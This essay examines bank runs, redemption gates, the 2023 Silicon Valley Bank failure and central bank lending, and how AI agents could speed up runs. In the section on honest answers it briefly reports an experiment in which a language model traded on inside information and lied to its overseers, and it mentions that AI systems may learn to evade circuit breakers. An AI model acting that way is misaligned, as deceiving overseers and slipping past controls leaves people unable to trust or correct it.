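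Ennis and Keister point to Argentina, where deposits fell steadily through most of 2001. On 30 November they fell by more than $2 billion, nearly 3 per cent. The next day the government announced a 90-day freeze on deposits, which it extended in various forms until early 2003. Courts made exceptions for depositors they decided urgently needed their money. Ennis and Keister find that such exceptions can make a run harder to rule out, even when the courts correctly identify the people in need.

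If automation lets people withdraw within minutes, 56 people may have withdrawn their money before any official has decided whether to freeze withdrawals. But a bank could also program its payment system to stop at a set point, which would make the threat of a freeze more believable. Someone could still restart payments, though, and the 19 people without their wages would soon ask for that.

### The bank holiday of March 1933

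The best-known successful pause came after a month-long run on American banks. According to Financial History (2023), the public held $7.25 billion in cash in the week to 8 March 1933, 35 per cent more than its average of $5.36 billion over the six weeks to 8 February. Many foreigners were asking for gold. By Friday 3 March, banks in most states had closed or were limiting withdrawals.

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday 4 March 1933 and closed every bank in the United States from Monday 6 March. Like the later closures in Cyprus and Greece, this one followed a weekend. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and depositors stood in line to put their money back. Within two weeks they had returned more than half the cash they had hoarded. On 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure, stock prices on the New York Stock Exchange rose by the largest one-day percentage up to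 that time.

The closure came with a deposit guarantee. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber gives most of the credit to the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on 9 March while the banks were shut. Roosevelt used the Act's emergency currency provisions to push the Federal Reserve into what amounted to 100 per cent deposit insurance at the banks that reopened, then explained the plan to the public in his first radio "fireside chat". Depositors therefore had little reason to withdraw their money when the banks reopened.

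The pause mattered because it gave Congress time to act, but we can't know how depositors would have behaved after a week's closure without the guarantee. The run continued despite earlier state closures, which suggests that a pause alone might not have stopped it. But the comparison isn't fair, because a depositor who saw banks close in the next state could still withdraw from her own bank, whereas the national holiday closed every bank at once. Diamond and Dybvig also cite Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's view that the Federal Reserve may have made the runs worse by preventing banks from suspending payments earlier. The holiday that followed was more severe than any previous suspension.

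### The 30 per cent line

Money market funds have provided the clearest test of a gate that investors can anticipate. These funds pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods. Investors use their shares much like a bank balance, but the shares are not covered by deposit insurance. "Prime" funds lend mainly to banks and companies. In 2008, one prime fund lost money on the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers and could no longer repay a full dollar per share, which set off a run on other prime funds.

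The SEC responded in 2010 by requiring funds to hold at least 30 per cent of their assets in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, government debt and anything else that turns into cash within a week. In 2014 it adopted rules, effective in 2016, that let a prime fund that fell below 30 per cent stop redemptions for up to ten business days in any 90-day period, charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on redemptions, or do both. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, expected this to reduce the risk of runs. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rules, and Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to redeem as a gate became more likely.

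In 1989 Merwan Engineer showed that people who are unsure when they will need their money may withdraw early for fear of a suspension. In *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014), Cipriani, Martin and colleagues showed that a gate can cause a run that would not otherwise have happened.

In a made-up example, a fund has 100 investors who put in 1 each. It holds 60 in cash and has lent 40 until Wednesday. Twenty investors need their money on Monday, 40 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday, but the 80 who don't need it on Monday only find out on Tuesday whether they need it that day or the next. On Monday, 40 per cent of those 80 hear that the loans are in doubt and will repay either 1.05 or 0.95 per unit. They will find out which on Tuesday.

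Without a gate, these informed investors lose nothing by waiting for the news. If it is bad, they can redeem at full value on Tuesday, and the fund will sell some loans early, at 0.9 per unit, to pay them. With a gate, the fund stops paying when its cash runs out. If the news is bad, it has 40 in cash on Tuesday, but 40 people need their money and 16 informed investors also want to leave. Two in seven of these 56 people must wait until Wednesday and accept 0.95. If someone who needed the money on Tuesday loses a further 7 per cent because of the delay, an informed investor who thinks bad news is more likely than not does better by redeeming on Monday.

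The fund could promise never to use its gate, but investors would have no reason to believe it, because on a bad Tuesday they would do slightly better as a whole if the fund shut the gate. If it paid everyone who asked to withdraw, the 24 long-term investors who had heard nothing would be left with about 0.88 each. In Ennis and Keister's model, the authority promises to freeze withdrawals and then relents, whereas this fund would promise not to freeze them and then do it anyway. Investors run in both cases because they expect the promise to be broken.

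Cipriani, Martin and colleagues prove that any fee, however small, can have the same effect if the news is bad enough. They also note that a fund considers only its own investors when deciding whether to shut the gate, although a run on one fund may frighten investors in others.

Their model assumes that only a minority hear the early news. Software that reads the news for everyone would change that. If more than half of the 80 people in the example heard the news on Monday and tried to withdraw, redemption requests would exceed the fund's cash that day, and the gate would shut before anyone knew whether the loans were bad.

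### What investors did in March 2020

In *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*, the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, called the theory interesting but doubted that it would hold in practice. The pandemic tested the theory less than four years after the rules took effect. Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions, about 30 per cent of those funds' assets.

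*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the 30 per cent line affected which funds lost money to withdrawals. It compared each fund's daily outflow with its weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. In normal times the two were unrelated. During the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9 per cent of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was strongest near the line. Among funds below 40 per cent, the same difference went with an extra outflow of about 2 per cent a day, a third more than among funds above 50 per cent.

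Li and colleagues found evidence that investors were worried about gates, and not simply avoiding funds that were short of cash. Investors worried only about cash should have cared at least as much about daily liquid assets, which turn into cash within a day. Funds published that figure too, but it had no connection with gates, and it did not predict outflows. In 2008, when prime funds had no such gates, each percentage point of weekly liquid assets made only about a seventh as much difference to outflows as in 2020, and withdrawals did not speed up near 30 per cent. The 2020 result also held when Li and colleagues used only the changes in liquid assets that came from loans falling due on dates fixed before the crisis.

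This is good evidence that investors were watching the threshold. BlackRock, which manages such funds, called the ratio an "amber flashing light" in a report to clients. But the study can't separate fear of a gate from fear of a fee, and daily publication of the ratio may have made both worse. It also doesn't show that the rule made the whole run larger. Institutional prime funds lost about 30 per cent of their assets in roughly two weeks in 2008 as well. The rule may have mainly affected which funds people left first, though the two crises had different causes and the 2020 run might have been smaller without it.

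No prime money market fund imposed a gate in March 2020. Only one, run by Northern Trust, had its weekly liquid assets fall below 30 per cent of its total assets, the level at which a gate was allowed. It let investors keep withdrawing, continued to shrink and decided to close that July. The run on the industry stopped after the Federal Reserve began lending against the funds' assets on 23 March.

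The 30 per cent line also affected how managers raised cash. Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, including 40 in weekly liquid assets, and investors withdraw 10. If the fund pays them entirely from liquid assets, the ratio drops to 30/90, or 33 per cent. To keep the ratio at 40 per cent, it must sell 6 of its longer-term loans, in a market that had almost frozen by mid-March 2020. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) describes the SEC's rules as a likely reason for managers to sell such assets at poor prices. If the fund sells no loans, the ratio reaches 30 per cent after investors withdraw about 14 per cent of its assets. At the average withdrawal rate of March 2020, that takes about five trading days, and any program that can read the fund's website could work out the date.

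In July 2023, three of the SEC's five commissioners approved new rules for money market funds. The two main changes, according to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms*, were that funds lost the power to impose temporary gates and that fees no longer depended on weekly liquid assets. Funds can still stop redemptions if they are closing permanently. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms and Changes to Reporting Requirements* (2023) adds that the minimum for weekly liquid assets rose from 30 to 50 per cent, and for daily liquid assets from 10 to 25 per cent. PLANADVISER reported that the ICI welcomed the end of the link between liquidity and gates as something it had "long supported".

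### Four other ways to slow withdrawals

A withdrawal rule that applies every day gives software no trigger to predict, but it burdens customers even in quiet years. Applying the rule only in a crisis burdens them less, until people start trying to withdraw before it takes effect. The four designs below balance these problems differently.

| Design | Who bears the cost | How software could get ahead of it |
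|---|---|---|
| Fee that rises with the day's withdrawals | People who leave on a busy day, including those who need cash | Forecast a busy day and leave the day before |
| Notice period | Every customer, through slower access | Give notice all the time and cancel it if nothing happens |
| Minimum balance held back | Every investor a little, and people who leave in a crisis the most | Leave well before losses look likely |
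| Limit on an agent's transfer speed | Customers with large, urgent payments | Start earlier, or split the money between accounts |

In 2023 the SEC chose a fee, which prime and tax-exempt funds for institutions must charge when a day's net redemptions exceed 5 per cent of the fund, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Investors can still watch for that threshold, but when it is crossed they lose a small part of their money instead of access to all of it. The ICI objected that the fee was expensive and complex.

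A fee with no threshold could rise by 0.1 percentage points for each 1 per cent of the fund that investors withdraw that day. Suppose an agent must sell within two days and sees a 30 per cent chance that investors will withdraw 20 per cent of the fund tomorrow, with almost no withdrawals otherwise. Its expected fee tomorrow is 0.6 per cent. The agent will sell today if today's fee is lower, but once more than 6 per cent of the fund has been withdrawn today, it does better to wait. Each withdrawal makes leaving that day less attractive, which is the reverse of a bank run. The fee may only spread withdrawals over two days, but it weakens the pre-emptive run in Cipriani and Martin's model, where investors who leave on the first day pay nothing.

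Such fees suit funds better than banks. To protect the people who stay, the fee should leave anyone who withdraws with what her share of the assets would fetch that day. In a money market fund, this might be 99 per cent of her balance. At the example bank in the first section, which holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans that sell for half their value, it would be 60 per cent. Few people would keep their wages in an account that might charge them 40 per cent to withdraw.

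Notice periods give a bank time to find a better price for its loans, so waiting would become a mistake only if more people left. Free agreements with a notice rule also helped the bank in the FRAIL simulations, but those agents could not game the rule. With a seven-day notice period and free cancellation, an agent could give notice every morning and cancel each request as it fell due. After the first week it could always leave at once, and the bank would learn nothing from its notices. A charge for cancelling would prevent this. A notice period imposed by the authorities during a crisis, for instance by turning current accounts into time deposits, has the same weakness as a gate, because people may expect it.

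The third design comes from a 2013 proposal by McCabe, one of Cipriani's co-authors, and others. As Li and colleagues describe it, investors could withdraw a small part of their recent balance only after a delay. How well this works depends on who takes the losses. Suppose 100 people have equal amounts in a fund, and 50 of them leave with 95 per cent of their money while the fund holds back the rest. The fund then loses 2 per cent of its original value. If everyone shares the loss in proportion to what they still have in the fund, those who stayed lose 3.8 per cent of their money and those who left lose only 0.2 per cent, so investors are still better off leaving. If the loss comes out of the held-back money first, those who left lose 4 per cent and those who stayed lose nothing.

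That second version gives even a very fast agent a reason to stay, at least while expected losses are smaller than the money held back. But 95 per cent of the money can still leave at once, so a bank with few liquid assets could fail before the remaining 5 per cent mattered.

Limits on transfer speed directly slow the loss of cash. If every agent may move at most 2 per cent of its owner's balance an hour, and all 100 depositors at the example bank try to leave, the bank's 20 in cash lasts ten hours. The limit also reduces the advantage of leaving early. An agent that starts two hours before the others withdraws only an extra 4 per cent of its owner's balance, but without a limit it could withdraw everything. Its owner might still tell it to start at a fainter sign of trouble, because a full withdrawal would take more than two days. The limit would also have to cover all of an owner's accounts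 and agents together, or she could raise it by adding more.

A dollar limit on withdrawals would mainly affect large depositors. At $1 million a day, almost no household would notice it, but the average withdrawal from Signature in March 2023, $11.6 million, would have taken 12 days. The limit would slow the depositors who ran, but it would also delay a company's payroll or the purchase of a building unless someone at the company could approve a faster payment. In a run, many finance directors would give that approval at once, and withdrawals would be as fast as they were in 2023.

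## Can central banks and supervisors act in time?

Slowing withdrawals saves a bank only if the bank uses the extra time to find cash. An American bank in trouble can borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window. The Federal Reserve first decides whether to lend. The bank then pledges assets as collateral, which the Federal Reserve can keep if the bank doesn't repay, and transfers them to an account the Federal Reserve controls. Finally, the Federal Reserve credits the bank with cash. This last step takes almost no time, because a central bank creates the money it lends, but the first three took too long for Silicon Valley Bank.

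### Silicon Valley Bank's search for cash

Withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank sped up late in the morning of 9 March 2023, Californian time, and the bank asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion. Home loan banks usually meet a request within minutes, according to *Federal Home Loan Banks*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. But they raise the money by selling debt while markets are open, and this request was very large and came late in the day. Officials also wanted to know why customers were withdrawing so much. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that the home loan bank offered a smaller loan, which Silicon Valley Bank turned down.

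The bank then tried to borrow from the discount window. At the end of 2022 it had pledged enough collateral there to borrow $5.3 billion, which would have covered about an hour of that Thursday's withdrawals. It asked the home loan bank to pass $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve, but the home loan bank first had to work out how much it needed to keep against the $30 billion it had already lent.

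Silicon Valley Bank also asked BNY Mellon, which held some of its securities, to send another $20 billion of them to the Federal Reserve. Silicon Valley Bank missed BNY Mellon's daily cutoff, but BNY Mellon agreed to an extension after the bank's chief executive phoned. The Federal Reserve required a test transfer first and did not extend its 4 p.m. deadline. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, cite a report that the Federal Reserve's board learned of the run only at noon in California, which may have left too little time to arrange an extension. Silicon Valley Bank ended the day overdrawn by about $958 million. The securities reached the Federal Reserve the next morning, but California's regulator closed the bank at 8.15 a.m., before it opened.

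The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) noted that the bank should have tested its emergency funding plan thoroughly. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank was not ready to move collateral quickly.

But faster transfers might not have been enough. The collateral already pledged and the two transfers would have supported loans of about $45 billion at most. Scott and Kortje estimate that the bank needed about $101 billion to cover its overdraft and the withdrawals queued for Friday. They argue that the bank was still solvent and had other assets to pledge.

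That decision would have been hard, given the bank's balance sheet. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had a market value of $76 billion, and its loans stood at $74 billion. Those assets also had to cover the $30 billion it owed the home loan bank. Even if the Federal Reserve counted the bonds at their full market value, it would have had to lend about 74 cents against every dollar of loans, including those to start-ups and investment funds, to reach $101 billion.

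It would also have had to decide overnight whether the bank was solvent. The bank's capital was about $16 billion, but its accounts left out $15.1 billion of losses on its bonds. Subtracting those losses left less than $1 billion to absorb any losses on its other assets. California's regulator called the bank insolvent. Barr told the Senate that the bank lacked the cash or collateral to keep up with withdrawals, but Scott and Kortje say the Federal Reserve has not published the calculations behind that judgement.

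### What the authorities did over the weekend

The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which rules out using the fund to repay uninsured depositors. The law allows an exception if the rule would seriously threaten financial stability. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. By Sunday evening they had agreed to exceptions for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

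The Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent for up to a year against the face value of government-backed bonds. The discount window lends at most a bond's market value, sometimes less a haircut of a few per cent, according to Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank*. Lending at face value would have let Silicon Valley Bank borrow about $15 billion more against its bonds. Wolf Street's *Fed Loaned $160 Billion to Banks and $142 billion to FDIC* notes that banks could pledge only bonds they already owned on 12 March, so they could not buy cheap bonds and borrow their full face value. In the first week, discount window lending rose by $148 billion and the new programme lent $12 billion. The Federal Reserve also lent $142 billion to the temporary banks the FDIC set up to replace the failed ones.

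Signature got more help than Silicon Valley Bank. It too missed the cutoff for transferring securities on Friday 10 March, but its home loan bank gave the Federal Reserve first claim on $7.1 billion of collateral, so it could still borrow. Scott and Kortje report that the Federal Reserve also extended Fedwire's hours for Signature. But on Sunday Signature had $7.9 billion in withdrawal requests and only $3 billion in liquid assets. The system for transferring securities was shut for the weekend, and New York's regulator closed Signature before a second agreement over collateral was ready.

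Over the same weekend, First Republic had time to agree with the home loan bank and the Federal Reserve on which lender had first claim on which loans. The agreement later allowed the bank to move up to $121 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve. It borrowed as much as $109 billion from the discount window and survived until 1 May, although its borrowing cost more than its assets earned.

These cases suggest that officials can arrange support over a weekend but not in an afternoon. If AI agents could empty a bank in minutes, the collateral would have to be in place before the run began.

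### A 30-day rule and a one-day run

After the 2008 crisis, regulators introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress:

liquid assets / (expected outflows − expected inflows) ≥ 100%.

Liquid assets are mainly cash, deposits at the central bank and government bonds at market value. Inflows, such as loan repayments, can offset at most 75 per cent of outflows. The international Basel standard sets minimum outflow rates for different kinds of deposit.

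| Type of deposit | Share assumed to leave within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Stable, insured household deposits | 3–5% |
| Other household deposits | 10% or more |
| Uninsured company deposits used for payroll and similar services | 25% |
| Other uninsured company deposits | 40% |
| Most deposits from financial firms | 100% |

Scott and Kortje give a run-off rate of 20 per cent for uninsured company deposits, but the Basel standard allows that rate only when insurance covers the whole balance.

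If the 40 per cent rate had applied to every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, the rule would have assumed that the bank would lose that share in a month. Customers withdrew a quarter of deposits in one day and tried to withdraw 87 per cent in two. The bank did not have to meet the ratio, because the Federal Reserve had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2019. The Federal Reserve (2023) estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Having to meet the ratio might therefore have made the bank prepare earlier, but the required assets would not have covered the run.

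Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits, 40 from insured households and 60 from uninsured companies. The rule assumes that 5 per cent of the insured deposits and 40 per cent of the uninsured deposits will leave, so outflows are 2 + 24 = 26. The bank expects inflows of 6, so it needs 20 in liquid assets. It holds 8 in cash and 14 in government bonds, a total of 22, so its ratio is 110 per cent. Its other assets are 86 in loans.

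If customers withdraw 25 over an eight-hour day, the cash lasts just over two and a half hours. Even if the bank turns every bond into cash at full value, it runs out of money about an hour before closing. If software sends the same orders within ten minutes, the bank has about three minutes to turn its bonds into cash.

In January 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, suggested requiring larger banks to cover five days of severe withdrawals, in addition to meeting the existing 30-day test. Banks could count what they were ready to borrow from the discount window. The five-day requirement would fit the runs of 2023 better than the 30-day test, but a bank with enough to cover the five-day total could still run short on the first day.

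### Pledging collateral in advance

The bank in the example could pledge loans to the central bank before any trouble. If the central bank lends 70 cents for each dollar of loans, the bank could pledge 20 in loans and borrow 14. Adding this to its liquid assets, it could pay out 36, enough to cover the first day's withdrawals. To pay every uninsured depositor, it would have to pledge about 54 of its 86 in loans.

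Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed a stricter version in 2016 that would require banks to pledge enough assets in advance to cover all their deposits and short-term debt. The central bank would value the assets in quiet times and tell each bank how much it could borrow, so it would already have done much of the work that Silicon Valley Bank's lenders faced on a Thursday afternoon. American regulators have asked for less. In July 2023 they encouraged banks to include the discount window in their emergency plans and to test it with small loans.

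Banks may still be reluctant to borrow from the discount window. The Richmond Fed explains that bankers fear a loan will suggest they have run out of other options. The chief executive of the bank PNC said in Bank Director (2024) that using the window for anything but a test amounts to telling the world you have failed. An AI agent that learned of such a loan might treat it as a reason to withdraw deposits. If every bank had to pledge collateral and borrow a little from time to time, a loan would reveal less about the bank that took it.

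Collateral does not remove the need to decide whether a bank is solvent. Suppose the bank in the example has deposits of 100 but its assets are really worth only 90. If the authorities close it at once, each deposit loses 10 per cent, so uninsured companies lose 6 and the insurance fund loses 4. If the central bank instead lends 38 against the loans, the companies can withdraw all 60 of their uninsured deposits. After the central bank takes back its 38, only 30 remains to cover the households' 40 of insured deposits, and the fund must pay the missing 10. Large depositors who expect such a rescue have less reason to care how the bank invests. This is an example of moral hazard, where people take more risks when someone else will bear the losses.

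### Longer hours and wider insurance

Scott and Kortje recommend longer hours for the systems that transfer collateral, a way to transfer it instantly, and better coordination between the Federal Reserve's board and its regional banks. A 2025 House bill, the Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act, would require the Federal Reserve to review how the discount window operates and plan improvements.

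Longer hours can also speed up a run if they apply to customers' payments but not to collateral. Instant payments already let smaller companies move money on a Saturday, when a bank cannot transfer securities to the Federal Reserve. A troubled bank would be safer if it could pledge assets whenever its customers could withdraw. That would require staff or software to value the assets at any hour, and it would take away some of the quiet time officials used in March 2023.

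Wider deposit insurance would reduce withdrawals rather than fund them faster. In May 2023 the FDIC favoured substantially raising the $250,000 limit for business payment accounts. In 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed covering up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest, except at the largest banks.

The proposal would protect many firms' payroll money and give their agents little reason to run. It would do much less for the ten largest depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, whose balances averaged $1.3 billion. A limit of $10 million would have left more than 99 per cent of that money uninsured. Covering all of it would stop them from running, but it would also remove their reason to choose a careful bank and require other banks to pay more into the insurance fund.

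### Lending without waiting for a person

Central banks traditionally decide during a crisis whether to step in. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that this may be too slow when AI systems are deciding whether to run. They propose lending facilities that start automatically on terms the central bank has announced in advance. In their model, a firm promise to step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount also removes AI systems' reason to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further.

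The example bank in the first section shows how this could work for deposits. It has 100 depositors and holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans. The loans repay 1.1 per unit if held but fetch only 0.5 in a hurried sale. Suppose the central bank will automatically lend 0.8 against each unit of loans, at no interest. The bank can then pay 84 depositors without selling any loans. If 84 leave, the loans eventually repay 88, the bank returns the 64 it borrowed, and the remaining 16 depositors share 24, or 1.5 each. Waiting pays more than leaving, so a depositor who trusts the promise has no reason to run.

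The promise cannot save a bank with bad loans. If the loans will repay only 0.9 per unit, the last 16 depositors get 0.5 each, so depositors are right to withdraw. If the loans repay 0.6, the central bank gets back only 48 of the 64 it lent. An automatic system could repeat that loss at many banks before anyone noticed that it had misvalued a whole type of loan.

False alarms matter less if the facility lends than if it buys assets. A bank that borrows because of a hoax can repay the next day, and the central bank loses nothing as long as the collateral is good. But a central bank that automatically buys bonds during a brief price swing may have to sell them later at a loss.

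Traders could also exploit a guaranteed limit on price falls. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 40, so it loses 10 on average. If the central bank always limits the loss to 10, the investment gains 5 on average, and a profit-seeking program should buy it. A high interest rate on emergency loans and strict limits on collateral would reduce this problem, but Danielsson and Uthemann do not specify a trigger, a rate or a size for their facilities. They warn elsewhere in the paper that AI systems may learn to get around rule-based measures such as circuit breakers, and the same objection applies to automatic lending.

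Banks found a way to profit from the 2023 lending programme even though people ran it. According to Brookings, their borrowing reached $161.5 billion by mid-January 2024, well after the panic, up from about $100 billion the previous June. Banks could borrow from the programme and deposit the money at the Federal Reserve, which paid them a higher rate than the programme charged. The Federal Reserve raised the programme's rate that month to stop them.

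Danielsson and Uthemann also want direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. A central bank could use these links to ask each firm's system how it would respond to a proposed rescue, add up the answers, send back the total and ask again. If the firms planned to withdraw a total of 40 at first, but 55 after learning that total, the central bank would know that its first offer was too small. In 2024, the Bank of England similarly asked financial firms how they would respond to a market shock, then let them adjust their responses. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson calls the links technically straightforward.

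Getting honest answers could be harder. A firm gains if its system overstates how readily it would run and so gets a more generous rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The authorities would therefore need to check the answers against firms' actual cash and trades, which would also help them notice a run as it began.

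### How far supervisors have got

*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank is testing how AI might affect financial markets. In a letter that Parliament's Treasury Committee published in April 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on herding that could worsen sell-offs. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, welcomed some of the Bank's work but criticised the Treasury for not yet using its powers over important technology suppliers. The Bank's tests concern trading in markets more than withdrawals from banks. In April, its financial policy committee said firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this could change quickly.

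American supervisors have issued little specific guidance. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) notes that it leaves out generative and agentic AI. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they placed on their agents, whether people approved important decisions, and how they could shut the agents down. Those questions focus on cybersecurity and on agents that banks control, but a run would more likely start with customers' agents.

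Foster demanded a plan for that kind of run at the June 2026 hearing. He told Banking Dive that the government should endorse free, open-source banking software that would show the Federal Reserve every bank's capital and available collateral in real time. If a run began at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, officials could see at once how much they could lend. He hoped programmers using AI could build a first version within six months to a year. The software would help most with small banks, which often lack the live records that large ones keep. The Federal Reserve would still have to take legal control of the collateral and decide whether the bank was solvent.

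None of the agencies appears to have published such a plan. Among senior officials, Barr came closest to an answer in his speech that November, though he spoke only for himself. Besides consent for each action, he called for strict checks on an agent's identity and technical limits on what it can do, according to Infobae. Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have gone further and do not let outside agents move customers' money. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

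## What does an institution lose by keeping safeguards that its rivals drop?

A bank that keeps outside agents away from its customers' accounts may lose those customers to a bank that lets agents in. Trading halts, gates and human approval carry a similar risk, because each costs money in an ordinary year and a rival that drops them can pass the saving on to customers. Danielsson expects banks to give in to this pressure. He argues that deploying AI gives a bank an immediate advantage, which forces its competitors to follow and leaves supervisors no choice but to go along. Part of the advantage is speed, since he thinks the first bank to act in a crisis is the most likely to survive.

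### A game between two funds

Suppose two investment funds compete for the same clients. Each can require a person to approve large trades, or drop that rule and let its software trade immediately. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a crisis. If both funds keep human approval, a crisis costs each of them 5 per cent of its assets. If both drop it, their programs sell at the same moment and each fund loses 15 per cent. If only one drops it, that fund sells early and loses 5 per cent. The other, still waiting for approval, sells after prices have fallen and loses 20 per cent. A fund that drops approval alone also earns an extra 0.5 percentage points a year, because it reaches good trades before its rival. If both drop it, neither is faster and the extra return disappears.

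The expected results, in percentage points a year, are:

- both keep approval: −0.02 × 5 = −0.1 each
- one drops it: 0.5 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.4 for that fund, and −0.02 × 20 = −0.4 for the other
- both drop it: −0.02 × 15 = −0.3 each

| | Fund B keeps approval | Fund B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A keeps approval | A −0.1, B −0.1 | A −0.4, B +0.4 |
| Fund A drops approval | A +0.4, B −0.4 | A −0.3, B −0.3 |

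Fund A does better by dropping the approval rule whatever B does. Dropping it improves A's return by 0.5 points if B keeps the rule and by 0.1 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both funds end up at −0.3 instead of the −0.1 they would get if both kept the rule. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to escape than a bank run because a fund gains by dropping the rule even if it trusts its rival to keep it, whereas a depositor who trusts the others to stay does best by staying too.

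Expecting a crisis doesn't give either fund a reason to keep approval. If the chance of a crisis is p and B keeps approval, A gets 0.5 − 5p by dropping it and −5p by keeping it, a difference of 0.5 for any p. If B drops approval, A gets −15p by dropping it and −20p by keeping it, so the advantage of dropping grows as a crisis becomes more likely. At a 10 per cent chance of a crisis, each fund would still drop approval, and both would end up at −1.5 instead of the −0.5 they would get if both kept it.

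A penalty for dropping approval can change a fund's choice. Suppose the penalty is c points a year, through fines or lost clients. If its rival keeps approval, the fund gains 0.5 − c by dropping it, so it will keep approval once c exceeds 0.5. A penalty above 0.1 is enough if the rival has already dropped approval. With a penalty between 0.1 and 0.5, one fund drops approval and the other keeps it. If crises were more common than one year in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 5p to deter a fund that expects its rival to drop approval.

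Accidents can have the same effect as a penalty. Faulty software cost Knight Capital most of the company in under an hour. If a fund without human approval has a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs 12 per cent of its assets, it loses an average of 0.6 points a year, more than it gains from speed. Keeping approval is then the better choice, and competition should favour the careful fund. But about 77 per cent of funds that took this risk would go five years without an accident. Their records would look better than the careful fund's, and clients might wrongly conclude that dropping approval was the better choice.

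### The race for trading speed

The game assumes that a fast firm takes profits from slower ones, and that the gain vanishes once everyone is fast. Stock and futures markets provide good evidence for both assumptions. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moves, the other should follow, and the first trader to notice can trade at the out-of-date price. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit on each contract hardly changed. During that period, one company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders had to keep paying for faster links to hold their place, although all of them would have been better off if none had done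 so.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using about two months of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including those from traders who tried to take a price but arrived too late. In a typical large company's shares, traders raced about once a minute, and the winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of trading, and six firms won most of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total for the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year.

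That is a lot of money for a trading firm, but it costs an ordinary investor little. The London races cost about 0.0042 per cent of the value traded. If investors bear all of it, a fund that sells and replaces its whole portfolio once a year loses less than 0.01 percentage points of return, about a sixtieth of the speed gain in the game. A pension fund therefore has little reason to give up human approval to keep pace with high-speed traders. Firms whose profits depend on trading first are under much more pressure to do so.

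Some of those firms dropped a safeguard to save time. Before 2011, brokers could let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker first checking the order's size and the client's credit. These checks took a little time, and a broker that insisted on them could lose its fastest clients. The research firm Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of American share trading in 2009. The practice ended because the SEC made every broker apply the checks, so no broker could gain an advantage by skipping them.

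Investors who dislike the race can choose a slower market. IEX, an American exchange that opened in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that fast traders cannot profit from its out-of-date prices. Its survival shows that some investors prefer a protected venue, but it handles only a few per cent of American share trading. A smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. A better design may not be enough to attract traders, partly because they want to be where other traders already are.

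### Where orders go during a halt

An exchange that halts trading when its rivals don't could lose orders to them. In the flash crash of May 2010, the New York exchange switched some shares to slower, partly manual trading when their prices moved too fast. Other exchanges could bypass it and keep trading, so orders went to markets with few buyers. The heads of the New York exchange and Nasdaq publicly blamed each other's systems. The halts that the SEC approved the next month applied to every exchange, so none could win business by staying open.

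In quieter times the New York exchange also paused trading in individual shares when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, but other venues could still trade them. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011) found in *When a Halt Is Not a Halt* that trading continued elsewhere during these pauses, at a higher cost than usual.

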